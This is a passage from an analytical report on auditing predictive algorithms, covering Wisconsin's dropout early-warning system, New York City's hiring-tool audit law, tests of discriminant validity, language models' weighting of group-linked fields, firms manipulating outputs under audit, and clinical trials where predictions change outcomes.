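A further analysis came closer to the test without outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues grouped their full model's predictions by school and found that, in most schools, nearly all pupils had almost the same predicted chance of graduating. But these predictions came from their own model, not from DEWS. Most predictions statewide were also between 0.9 and 1, which left little room for variation within a school. The analysis also gave every school equal weight, although five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts. Predictions could therefore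 vary widely in the schools with the most dropouts without changing the finding about most schools.

### What an auditor could have learned in the first year

In the 2013–14 school year, an auditor could have predicted the new DEWS scores from school and district features and calculated how much of the scores' variance those features explained. With more than 50,000 eighth-graders, the estimate would have been precise, and schools' responses to the scores could not have affected it.

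If the share had been close to 100%, the auditor could have told the department that DEWS was mainly ranking schools. More than four years before the first of these pupils graduated, the department could then have reconsidered whether to send money to schools. A low share would have shown that DEWS distinguished between schoolmates, but not that it did so correctly.

The auditor would also have had trouble interpreting the variation within schools. If scores are weakly calibrated, that variation measures how much the scores add to context, but the DEWS scores exaggerated differences in risk. White pupils with a score of 0.35 graduated 80% of the time. Suppose those with a score of 0.95 graduated 97% of the time. A 60-point gap in scores would then correspond to a 17-point gap in graduation rates, and an auditor who assumed calibration would have overstated the covariance between scores and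 graduation by a factor of about 3.5.

Differences between schools would have been misleading too. If every pupil at a White school and a non-White school had an 80% chance of graduating, the average score would be about 0.35 at the White school and 0.6 at the non-White school. Context would then explain a large difference in scores even though pupils at both schools were equally likely to graduate. If the non-White school had a lower graduation rate, the two schools' average scores might be equal and hide a real difference. Nobody could have corrected these errors in 2013, because checking calibration requires outcomes. Testing the labels would have been safer, because schools acted on them and the bound on how informative a yes/no label can be does not depend on calibration.

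### Does it follow that individual scores are unnecessary?

Perdomo and colleagues conclude that Wisconsin could have targeted help just as well by using school and district features alone. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that help adds a fixed amount, such as five percentage points, to the graduation chance of any pupil who is not already very likely to graduate. The most at-risk 11% of the test set is about 4,400 pupils, so a five-point increase would lead to about 220 more graduates with either model.

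But this assumption would make almost any targeting unnecessary. If help adds five points for everyone whose chance is below 95%, the state would do just as well choosing pupils at random from that large group as it would ranking pupils or schools.

Suppose instead that help works for one in eight of the pupils who would otherwise fail to graduate on time. The group chosen with all features contains about 1,720 such pupils, and the group chosen by school and district about 1,410. Help would then produce about 215 and 176 extra on-time graduates respectively, so using the individual features would increase the benefit by 22%. A third possibility, which Perdomo and colleagues suggest, is that help works best for pupils who are already close to graduating. This would favour the school-based group, whose attendance and test scores are better.

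The study can't distinguish between these possibilities because its estimate of the label's effect comes from pupils with nearly identical scores. Perdomo and colleagues note that early warning systems also use risk alone to measure pupils' need for help. This is a fair criticism of DEWS, but it doesn't show that the benefit is the same at every level of risk.

Targeting by school also misses some struggling pupils in stronger schools. The full model gave 10% of the test set, or about 4,000 pupils, less than a 90% chance of graduating even though the school-based model did not place them in its high-risk group. However, a tenth of all the full model's predictions were below 0.8, so its own high-risk group would have included only pupils with less than roughly an 80% chance. Pupils with a chance of, say, 85% would get no help under either method, so fewer than 4,000 would lose help in a switch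 from the full model to the school-based one.

Very few of these pupils are in the best schools. Fewer than 0.05% of all pupils were both in the top 11% by school and district features and less than 85% likely to graduate. Perdomo and colleagues argue that the pupils who miss out attend better-resourced schools, where counsellors probably have more time for them. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

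The case for helping schools is strongest when the help applies to a whole school, such as smaller classes or better buildings. In the five high schools that account for a tenth of the state's dropouts, about 70% of pupils graduate on time, the same rate as among all pupils with a high-risk label. A list of graduation rates is enough to find those schools. Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying their conclusions to places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

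### When individual prediction is worth its cost

*Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2024) turned the Wisconsin argument into a general model with two planners. One buys individual predictions and spends the rest of the budget on the worst-off people. The other buys none, ranks units such as schools by how many of their members are doing well, and helps the lowest-ranked units first.

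In the simplest version, the second planner helps everyone in the chosen units. Let r be the average share of people who are too well off to benefit fully, and let units be spread evenly from (1 − g)r to (1 + g)r, so that g measures inequality between them. Let b be the budget as a fraction of the cost of helping everybody. Choosing by unit is guaranteed to do at least as well if prediction would take up at least this share of the budget:

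r(1 − g(1 − b))

With r = 0.5, g = 0.8 and enough money to help a tenth of the population, the threshold is 14%. If the units are more alike, with g = 0.2, it rises to 41%. If g stays at 0.8 but there is enough money to help half of the population, the threshold is 30%. Prediction is therefore easiest to justify when units are similar and the budget is large. Shirali and colleagues used household incomes in real school districts and assumed that prediction costs 20% of the budget. They found that choosing by district did better around Los Angeles and choosing by individual did better in Utah.

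The result depends heavily on the price of prediction. DEWS used data that districts already reported to the state, so its price may have been low. The full model also assumes that staff in each unit can avoid helping most of the people who need help least. Teachers who do this are also targeting individuals, but with their own knowledge instead of a statewide score.

In *Who Pays the RENT?*, Mashiat, Fowler and Das (2025) accept that this assumption may hold for schools but argue that it does not hold for door-to-door visits to prevent evictions. Using court records from St. Louis, they found that targeting individual properties reached considerably more of the high-risk ones than canvassing whole neighbourhoods. St. Louis is one of the most segregated cities in the United States, yet its eviction risk was too spread out for neighbourhood targeting to match individual targeting. The segregation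 of Wisconsin's schools therefore does not by itself settle the question there.

A state can also expand a programme to help more people. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares expanding capacity with improving prediction, using a prediction-access ratio. This is the gain from a small increase in capacity divided by the gain from an equal increase in R², where the gain is the additional share of the worst-off people whom the programme reaches. If the ratio is 2, expanding capacity is the better investment unless it costs more than twice as much as improving prediction. In the paper's mathematical model, improving prediction reaches more of the worst-off mainly when R² is close to 0 or 1. In between, expanding capacity usually reaches more of them, especially when capacity is small.

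They checked this on records of 274,515 German jobseekers. About 15% of the jobseekers' spells of unemployment lasted more than a year. Their best model had an R² of 0.15. A decision tree simple enough to fit on one sheet of paper found only 1–8% fewer of the people at risk.

In Wisconsin, the school-based model would have to select at least 5,360 pupils instead of 4,400 to include as many future non-graduates as the full model does. The number is probably higher, because the next schools on the list have higher graduation rates. If the goal is to reach these pupils, collecting individual features is worthwhile when it costs less than helping 22% more pupils.

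School and district features are also available as soon as a child enrols, whereas DEWS used individual records that took years to accumulate. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) models the choice between helping early and waiting for more data. It concludes that helping earlier does more good when inequality is high or the budget is large, even though individual predictions improve with time.

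We still don't know which Wisconsin students benefit from help, but finding out may take less data than it seems. *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates* (Hardt and Casacuberta, 2026) considers a planner who runs an experiment to decide which groups to help. The planner only needs to know whether each group's benefit is high enough to qualify for help, and for most groups a rough estimate is enough. If benefits are spread smoothly across groups, getting within 10% of the best possible result takes roughly a tenth of the data needed to estimate every group's benefit to a similar accuracy.

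### The end of DEWS

The Markup published its investigation in April 2023. A department spokesperson replied that the analysis was not racist but "math that reflects our systems". Civil-rights groups took up the case later that year. García Mathewson explains in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* that a US government body that treats people differently by race must show that the treatment is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Preventing dropouts is a compelling interest, but the state had no firm evidence that DEWS prevented any. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union suggested using aggregate data where that would suffice, which is close to what Perdomo and colleagues had proposed.

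The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction told districts in a letter that it was withdrawing the scores as of October 12, 2023. It called this a pause to explore tools that would meet schools' current needs. The letter did not mention race, accuracy or graduation rates. In August 2026, the department's website still said the system's future was being evaluated.

Wisconsin's on-time graduation rate reached 92% in 2024–25, the highest since the current measure began in 2009–10, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *New, certified student data available on DPI's WISEdash Public Portal*. Students due to graduate that year were in eighth grade in 2020–21, when DEWS was still running, so the rate is not evidence of how schools manage without the system.

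## Audits of hiring tools, admissions models and language models by their outputs

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required some employers to have a predictor's outputs compared with facts about people's backgrounds. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls the law the first of its kind in the United States. The law covers software that scores or selects people for jobs and promotions, if the employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule human judgment. Every year, an independent auditor must compare how the tool scores or selects people of different sexes and races, and the employer must publish a summary.

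The audit doesn't consider whether the selected candidates turned out to be good employees, so selective labels are not a problem.

### The impact ratio

The main statistic in these audits is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a tool advances 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. US regulators generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied with it, though it may have broken other laws against discrimination.

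In this example, W is sex and h(X) is the tool's yes/no label. Ratios of 1 for both sexes would mean demographic parity. In the test of outputs against context on the same data, the overall selection rate of 45% gives the labels a variance of 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. The backward rounding baseline is the average variance within the two groups, (0.25 + 0.24)/2 = 0.245. Sex therefore explains only 1% of the variance in labels, although the impact ratio is on the borderline of the four-fifths rule.

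The two measures can differ even more when selection is rare:

| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | Variance in labels explained by sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72% | 0.8 | 5.3% |
| 50% | 40% | 0.8 | 1.0% |
| 5% | 4% | 0.8 | 0.06% |

When a tool rejects almost everyone, knowing an applicant's sex barely helps an auditor guess that applicant's result, so sex accounts for only a small share of the variance in results. For such a tool, a share close to zero is not evidence of equal treatment, and the impact ratio is the better measure.

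For tools that give scores instead of selecting people, the law replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Gerchick and colleagues object that employers don't use the median as their cutoff. Suppose women's scores are spread evenly between 40 and 60 and men's between 20 and 80. Half of each group scores above 50, so both impact ratios are 1. But if the employer interviews everyone who scores above 65, it will interview a quarter of the men and none of the women.

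### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues looked for every audit that employers or vendors had published under the law by early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public collection, and they found 116 audits in 44 reports. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a published audit. The rest may not have broken the law, because employers have wide latitude to decide whether their tools are covered. An outsider therefore can't tell an exempt employer from one that ignored the law, which is the problem *Null Compliance* (2024) is named after.

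In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone.

The 53% figure sounds worse than it is, because each audit contains many ratios. An earlier analysis of 13 reports found 386 ratios, about 30 per report, and 96% of them were above 0.8. If each of 30 ratios had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, 71% of reports would contain at least one low ratio. Some low ratios probably occur by chance in small groups, although the law lets auditors exclude groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

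Missing data are a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several cases the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that all x unknown applicants belonged to one group, and that the tool had selected either none or all of them. The group's true selection rate then lies between

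selected/(applicants + x) and (selected + x)/(applicants + x)

In the example with 40 of 100 women selected, if another 20 applicants were of unknown sex, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 33% to 50%, and their impact ratio from 0.67 to 1. Across the audits that reported enough information, 70% of ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. That case is unlikely, since the unknown applicants can't all belong to every group at once. Under the assumption that they had the same mix of groups as the known applicants, the figure was 28%.

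An output audit also needs outputs from the tool as the employer uses it, and many of these audits may have lacked them. The law lets an auditor pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. An auditor can also use "test data" when there is too little real data, and auditors did so in 16% of the reports. In one of these audits, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the impact ratios would be close to 1 for any tool.

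### Enforcement in New York

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the department's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. The department had also reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the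 tools where appropriate.

Enforcement may now become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division. The commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The alert advises companies to list their automated hiring tools, though it also describes pricing and subscriptions as priorities for the department.

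Stricter enforcement would produce more audits and more accurate ones, but a separate city agency that enforces anti-discrimination laws would be responsible for acting on a low impact ratio.

### Does a score predict race better than its target?

An impact ratio measures how outputs differ between groups, but an auditor still has to decide how much difference is too much. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a relative standard. A score should predict its intended target better than it predicts something it isn't meant to measure, a property psychologists call discriminant validity. The unintended target could be race or sex, or anxiety for a tool meant to diagnose depression.

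Often nobody can observe the intended target, such as whether an applicant would thrive at law school. Coston's test therefore uses substitute outcomes, such as grades. It works as follows:

1. Choose one or more acceptable substitutes for the target and one forbidden quantity. All of them must be yes/no variables.
2. On one part of the data, fit a separate S-shaped curve for each variable, which converts the score into a probability of that variable. This is called Platt scaling.
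3. On another part, calculate the loss for each person and each variable.
4. If there is one substitute, test whether the forbidden quantity tends to have the higher loss. If there are several, rank the losses for each person, then compare the forbidden quantity's average rank with what random shuffling of the losses would produce.

The score passes if it predicts the forbidden quantity significantly worse than the substitutes. Any other result is inconclusive, because the sample may have been too small.

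Coston tried this on records of US law students. A logistic regression used their admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether their first-year grades would be above the median. The resulting score predicted race, recorded only as white or non-white, much better than it predicted academic success:

| Variable | AUC of the score |
|---|---|
| First-year grades | 0.63 |
| Overall law-school grades | 0.65 |
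| Passing the bar exam | 0.76 |
| Race | 0.89 |
| Sex | 0.50 |

The first model passed the test for sex but not for race, which had the lowest loss of the four variables for 91% of students. Another version, which Coston trained to remove information about race, didn't pass either. When Coston trained the model to predict bar passage instead of its original target, the AUC for race was 0.90.

The AUC for race is striking, but the formal test adds little to it because 93% of the students in the data were white. Even a useless score that is the same for everyone would fail the test. Platt scaling would turn that score into a 93% probability of being white and a 50% probability of above-median grades, giving an average log loss of about 0.25 for race and 0.69 for grades. Race would have the lower loss for 93% of students, which is roughly the figure Coston found for the real score.

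Coston's check with family income points to the same problem. About 8% of applicants were in the highest income category, and the score could hardly identify them, with an AUC of 0.54. The score still didn't pass, because its loss was lower for income than for grades for 92% of people. Coston argues that Platt scaling prevents differences in base rates from distorting the comparison. Scaling corrects the average probability for each variable, but a lopsided variable remains easier to predict than an evenly split one. Comparing each loss with that of a constant guess would help, as it does in the test of outputs against context.

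The output test gives a more moderate picture of the law-school model. With a two-group context, the share of variance that W explains is the square of the correlation between W and the score. The correlation with race was 0.39, so race explains about 15% of the variance in scores. For the version trained to remove race, the correlation was 0.10 and the share was 1%. That training evidently did remove most of the linear relation, even though the falsification test didn't register the improvement. (The data also lack some records, particularly for non-white applicants, so none of these figures may hold for applicants in general.)

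Coston also tested whether COMPAS predicts re-arrest within two years better than it predicts that a defendant is under 25. The AUCs were 0.70 and 0.69, and COMPAS didn't pass. This result may have the same flaw, since among the tenth of defendants with the highest scores, only a third were under 25, while almost three quarters were re-arrested. COMPAS also narrowly failed when race was the forbidden quantity. The p-value was 0.0255, and the limit was 0.025 because Coston was running two tests. COMPAS would have passed a test of race alone at the usual 5% level.

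Unlike the backward rounding baseline, this test needs outcomes. A law school would have to wait at least a year for first-year grades and would have none for the applicants it rejected. The auditor must also assume that the substitutes reflect the real target better than the forbidden quantity does, which is questionable for arrests.

The relative standard is also difficult to meet when the outcome itself is hard to predict. A model of teenagers' life outcomes with an R² of 0.03 would probably fail it for any background fact that its scores reflect even moderately.

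### How much should a language model rely on a group-linked field?

Background facts can legitimately help prediction, so an auditor would ideally know how much a predictor should depend on them. In a simulation, the researcher decides this. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) used a simulation to test four language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.7-max and GPT-5.6 Terra.

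Each prompt described two simulated patients with a list of numbers, and the model chose which patient should get priority. Some of the numbers always helped predict a patient's risk. The others, called proxies, tended to be higher in one of two hidden groups. The prompt never mentioned the groups, and Wu and Xiao controlled how much the proxies contributed to risk. In the main experiments, the prompt also included 80 example patients with their risk scores, so a model could learn how the numbers related to risk.

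To measure reliance on the proxies, they replaced one patient's proxy values with those the patient would have had in the other group and changed nothing else. Reliance is the resulting change in the probability that the model picks that patient. They made the same replacement for a Bayesian linear regression fitted to the same 80 examples, to show roughly how much reliance the examples justify.

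When the proxies contributed nothing to risk, the regression's average reliance on them was zero, but the language models' was between 21 and 29 percentage points. Wu and Xiao then increased how much of the variation in risk the proxies explained, using four levels from none to about a third. The regression's reliance rose from 0 to 23 points, while the language models' barely changed. For every point the regression adjusted, the first three models adjusted by an average of 0.05 points, with bounds of −0.04 and 0.13. Repeated measurements of GPT-5.6 Terra gave 0.28, with a wide interval from 0.05 to 0.53.

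DeepSeek's results show why an auditor needs to know the truth here. Its reliance was 24 points when the proxies were worthless, which is a serious error, and 21 points when the regression's was 23, which is about right. If an auditor saw only the choices, for patients who differed only in their proxies, with half from each group and an average selection rate of 50%, group membership would explain 5.8% of the variance in choices in the first case and 4.4% in the second. The auditor could not tell from these two numbers that only the second case's reliance was justified.

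Measuring accuracy wouldn't have answered the question either. The models ranked patients more accurately when the proxies were informative, but mostly because the correct ranking was then closer to the choices they were already making. For Qwen, this shift accounted for 12 of the 15 points of improvement.

Part of the unjustified reliance came from how the prompt displayed the proxies. Wu and Xiao divided each worthless proxy into four bins and labelled them either "level 1" to "level 4" or with arbitrary two-letter codes:

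| Model | Reliance with original numbers | With ordered levels | With arbitrary codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21 | 8.6 | −1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24 | 10.1 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 25 | 26.8 | 10.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29 | 7.3 | 2.0 |

The levels and codes carry the same information, yet all four models relied more on the levels, although the difference for DeepSeek was small enough to be chance. The models may treat a higher level as a sign of greater need. If so, real fields such as income bands and credit tiers could have the same effect, because they are ordered and often differ between groups. An auditor can check this with little effort by relabelling the field and running the model again.

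Wu and Xiao also tested Sonnet on real hospital records, using patients' insurers and admission sources as the proxies. These are unordered categories, and replacing them changed the model's choices by only 0.2 points on average. But a patient's insurer could still have a large effect. When they changed it from Blue Cross to Medicaid, under a rule that justified a shift of 10.4 points, Sonnet's choices shifted by 40.3 points.

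The main results come from simplified patients and four models, so the exact numbers may not hold for other tasks or newer models. Reliance is hard to interpret in those settings too. In a real hospital, an auditor would need outcomes to estimate how much weight a field should get.

### Firms that change their outputs for an audit

All these audits assume that the auditor sees the same outputs as everyone else. A firm that knows what the auditor measures could answer the auditor's queries with a fair model and then go back to a more profitable one. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) studied how far an auditor with only black-box access can guard against this.

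Godinot and colleagues used a framework by Yan and Zhang in which the firm first declares the family of models it uses, such as decision trees. The auditor then submits a limited number of cases and records the yes/no answers. Afterwards the firm may switch to any model in the declared family that gives the same answers on those cases. It can't change those answers, because the auditor could resubmit the cases and detect the change. An audit is manipulation-proof if no permitted switch could change the measured quantity by more than a small amount. Godinot and colleagues focused on the difference in "yes" rates between two groups, which can be calculated without outcomes.

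If the family of possible models is restrictive, each answer limits how the model can treat other cases, so choosing cases well may help the auditor. But it has been proved that no strategy for choosing cases gives a better guarantee than random sampling if the family can fit any pattern of answers. In that case, the answers on the audited cases don't limit how a replacement model could treat the others.

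That guarantee is weak. Suppose a platform makes decisions about 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and an auditor checks 100 of each and finds a "yes" rate of 50% in both groups. The platform then switches to a model that accepts all of the remaining men and none of the remaining women. The true rates become 95% for men and 5% for women, yet every answer the auditor recorded is still correct. Even if the auditor had checked half of each group, the rates could still have ended up at 75% and 25%.

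Random sampling accurately measures the model that was running during the audit, but it can't constrain a flexible model afterwards. Godinot and colleagues also found in experiments that higher-capacity models, which can fit more patterns, were harder to audit robustly. They conclude that regulators need more than black-box access.

Auditors can make this switch harder by using records of decisions about real applicants instead of submitting their own cases. The firm would then have to falsify its records or treat real people differently during the audit period. Repeating the audit at unannounced times would also help. New York's annual audits offer limited protection against the switch because the law allows both pooled data and test data.

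A firm can also manipulate the test of outputs against context without switching models, by adding noise to the scores it reports. In the earlier example with four scores, W explained 80% of the variance. If the firm randomly added or subtracted 0.2 from each reported score, W would explain only 44%, and the firm could still use the original scores for its decisions. An auditor can avoid this problem by testing the decisions themselves, such as who got an interview.

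## Clinical and field studies of predictions that change outcomes

The case against outcome audits depends partly on how often predictions change outcomes, and by how much. For this to happen, someone has to act differently because of a prediction, and that action has to change the outcome that the auditor uses. Suppose a hospital's alerts lead doctors to treat an extra 20% of flagged patients, and treatment prevents half of the events that the model predicts. Events among flagged patients then fall by 10%. If doctors ignore the alerts or the treatment doesn't work, the outcomes stay the same and the audit doesn't have this problem.

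An effect on decisions doesn't prove that an audit will go wrong. Effects on outcomes are harder to measure. In Wisconsin, for example, the estimated gain in graduation was 4.8 points, but the interval included zero. Studies of a few systems can't give a rate for predictors in general, but they show how large the effects are in particular settings.

### Accurate models that harm patients

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer to relieve their symptoms. Experts advise the centre to treat fewer people because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and treats only patients with a good forecast. Patients with fast-growing tumours lose their treatment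 because those tumours are more deadly. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefited from it.

In a hypothetical example, half of the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 70% of them survive for six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with treatment and 20% without it. An auditor would see overall survival fall from 55% to 45% under the new policy, while the model's AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75. The AUC rises because survivors are easier to rank above non-survivors when the patients with the worse forecast die more often.

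A calibration check would do better here, because the model forecast 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved more generally that if a model is calibrated both on the historical data and after deployment, then either nobody's treatment changed or the changes made no difference to the outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions.

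This proof assumes that patients differ in a single yes/no feature and that doctors used to treat either everyone or no one. Each score then belongs to only one kind of patient. In a model with many features, different kinds of patients can share a score, and the effects of deployment on them can cancel out. If deployment lowers survival by 10 points for half of the patients who score 0.4 and raises it by 10 points for the other half, the model remains calibrated. Unchanged calibration is therefore good evidence that outcomes changed little on average at each score, but some patients may still have gained or lost a lot.

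Retraining would also hide the problem. A new model fitted to the centre's latest records would forecast 20% survival for fast-growing tumours and be perfectly calibrated, while the centre kept refusing treatment to the same patients. The test of outputs against context wouldn't reveal the harm either, because it doesn't measure what happens to patients.

In the same simple setting, an auditor can work out whether a model helped or harmed patients from the change in its AUC. The model changes treatment for only one of the two groups, so a rise in AUC means that this group's outcomes moved further from the other group's. Whether that is good depends on which group it was:

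| Doctors used to treat | With the model, they treat | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Only patients with a good forecast | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Only patients with a good forecast | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Only high-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Only high-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for checking models that hospitals have already deployed without a proper evaluation. For new models, they prefer a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

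The paper used no patient data, so it doesn't show how often such harm occurs. Its simulations produced harmful models with ordinary treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1, so the problem doesn't need extreme assumptions. The closest real practice it mentions is in small-cell lung cancer, where doctors use prognostic scores to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. Whether this harms those patients depends on whether treatment really is futile for them.

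*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives another hypothetical example, in which retraining can make the harm worse. A hospital offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After enough cases like this, the retrained model predicts a 0% chance for such patients. If ECMO technology improves in the meantime, the hospital won't find out that it could now save some of them.

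### Models that look worse because they helped

Most hospital alerts are meant to prevent the event they predict, which has the opposite effect on an audit. In another of Balcarcel and colleagues' examples, a model flags a patient with sepsis as likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure stays normal, so an auditor would count the alert as a false alarm.

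Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated the problem with a published model that uses health records. They took patients whom the model had flagged but doctors had not treated, and changed each patient's record, with some probability, to show a treatment. If a patient whose record they changed had suffered the predicted outcome, they removed that outcome with a second fixed probability, to represent a treatment that worked. As both probabilities approached 1, the measured AUC fell significantly, although the model and its predictions had not changed.

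The effect on other measures can be larger. In a further simulation, the chance of treatment rose by 16 percentage points. As a result, the model's observed sensitivity (the share of true cases it flags) was off by about 40%, and its positive predictive value (the share of flagged patients who are true cases) was off by about 65%. These figures depend on how often the simulated doctors responded and how well their treatments worked, so they are not estimates for any real hospital.

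Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and that without extra treatment, 40 of the flagged patients and 10 of the others would deteriorate. Doctors respond by treating half of the flagged patients, and treatment works 60% of the time, so it prevents 12 of the 40 cases. The positive predictive value falls from 40% to 28%, and sensitivity falls from 80% to 74%. But 10 of the 900 unflagged patients still deteriorate. Ansari and colleagues point out that results for unflagged patients remain reliable if the model influences doctors only through its alerts. In that case, an auditor can still check whether the patients the model rated as safe stayed well.

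Falls in accuracy at real hospitals are harder to interpret. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* (2026) reports a small but statistically significant fall in AUC for a model that predicts death after surgery. Clinicians had sometimes acted on its output, which could explain the fall. But the original data included outpatients, while the new data covered only inpatients. Outpatients rarely die after surgery, so they are easy to rank below the sickest inpatients. Leaving them out could lower the AUC even if every clinician ignored the model.

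Patients also change over time. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (2026) cites a study that followed four models through 1.83 million records over two and a half years, and their accuracy gradually declined because patients' characteristics shifted. It also cites a simulation based on 130,000 intensive care admissions, in which acting on a model's predictions reduced its accuracy. An auditor who sees only the decline can't tell whether it came from changes in the patients or from people acting on the predictions.

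The same difficulty affects the development of new models. Scotland's health service uses a score called SPARRA to predict emergency hospital admissions. GPs can already see the third version's scores and may intervene, and *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (2024) describes this as a practical problem for the next version. If GPs keep high-risk patients out of hospital, a model trained on the resulting records may rate those patients as safe, as happened with the tutored pupils in the earlier school example.

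### Trials of predictions in hospitals

A randomised trial can directly measure whether showing predictions to doctors changes outcomes. The best evidence here that it can is a trial described in the review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026). The trial randomised 15,965 hospital patients under the care of 39 physicians. For one group, physicians received a report based on each patient's electrocardiogram, with a warning if the predicted risk of death was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of this group had died, compared with 4.3% of the control group.

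The warnings mainly benefited patients whom the model rated as high-risk. Their death rate was 31% lower when the physician got the warning (95% confidence interval, 10% to 47%). Because the model predicted death, this effect would distort an audit. If the model correctly gave some patients a 20% risk of dying without a warning, only about 14% would die with one, and an auditor would conclude that the model had overstated their risk by more than 40%.

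A similar trial found no such effect. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (2025) tested a model for detecting hearts that pump out too little blood with each beat. Doctors ordered heart ultrasounds, which are used to confirm the condition, for 17.1% of patients in the group with the model's results and 17.3% in the control group. The death rates were 4.3% and 4.5%. There was also no difference among patients the model rated high-risk.

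The scan results matter to an auditor because a scan shows whether the model was right. If the model had prompted more scans, it would have changed which patients had a recorded outcome, even if it changed no one's heart condition. The trial rules out a large change in the scan rate, which was between 8% lower and 9% higher with the model than without it. The result for deaths is less precise and is compatible with anything from a 16% reduction to a 17% increase.

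### Two scores for the same applicant

Outside medicine, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at a selective US university that had stopped relying on standardised test scores and wanted a model to help admissions officers decide which applications needed attention. The researchers trained two models on past applications to predict whether the university would admit someone, one with a single year of data and the other with two. The models had nearly the same AUC on held-out applicants, at 0.87 and 0.88.

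Officers saw a score from 1 to 10 alongside each application. The score came from the first model for 9,765 randomly chosen applications and from the second model for the other 9,780. Officers didn't know which model had produced it. The models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants (73.2%), and these differences averaged about two points. For each of these applicants, whether officers saw the higher or the lower score was random.

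Seeing the higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33), which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The effect was also close to zero among applicants who got a 9 or 10 from at least one model, for whom a response would have mattered most.

Lee and colleagues say that their data rule out effects of more than about one percentage point. But the university admitted only about 4% of the applicants on whom the models disagreed, so an increase of one point would have raised their chances by a quarter. The study's estimate implies a relative increase of about a tenth. The experiment therefore shows that officers didn't simply follow the scores, but it doesn't rule out an influence large enough to matter to some applicants.

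If officers had responded to the scores, larger differences should have had larger effects. The results are too erratic to show this pattern. Combining the published estimates for differences of four to six points gives an increase of 1.8 percentage points, which would be statistically significant if it were the only comparison. Adding the applicants with a three-point difference reduces the increase to almost zero.

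For most predictors, a change in decisions distorts an audit only if it also changes the predicted outcome. Here a change in decisions would have been enough, because the models predicted the officers' own decisions. If officers had admitted people because of their scores, the scores would have looked more accurate than they were. The nearly null result suggests that an auditor could compare these scores with admissions without much distortion from the particular score that officers saw.

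The experiment can't show what the officers would have done without any score, because they had one for every applicant. It also can't distinguish officers who ignored the scores from officers who used them but didn't care about small differences. The university's process probably limited the scores' influence, because experienced staff read essays and recommendation letters, and no applicant advanced or was eliminated because of a score alone. A bank that automatically rejects everyone below a cutoff would get a very different result.

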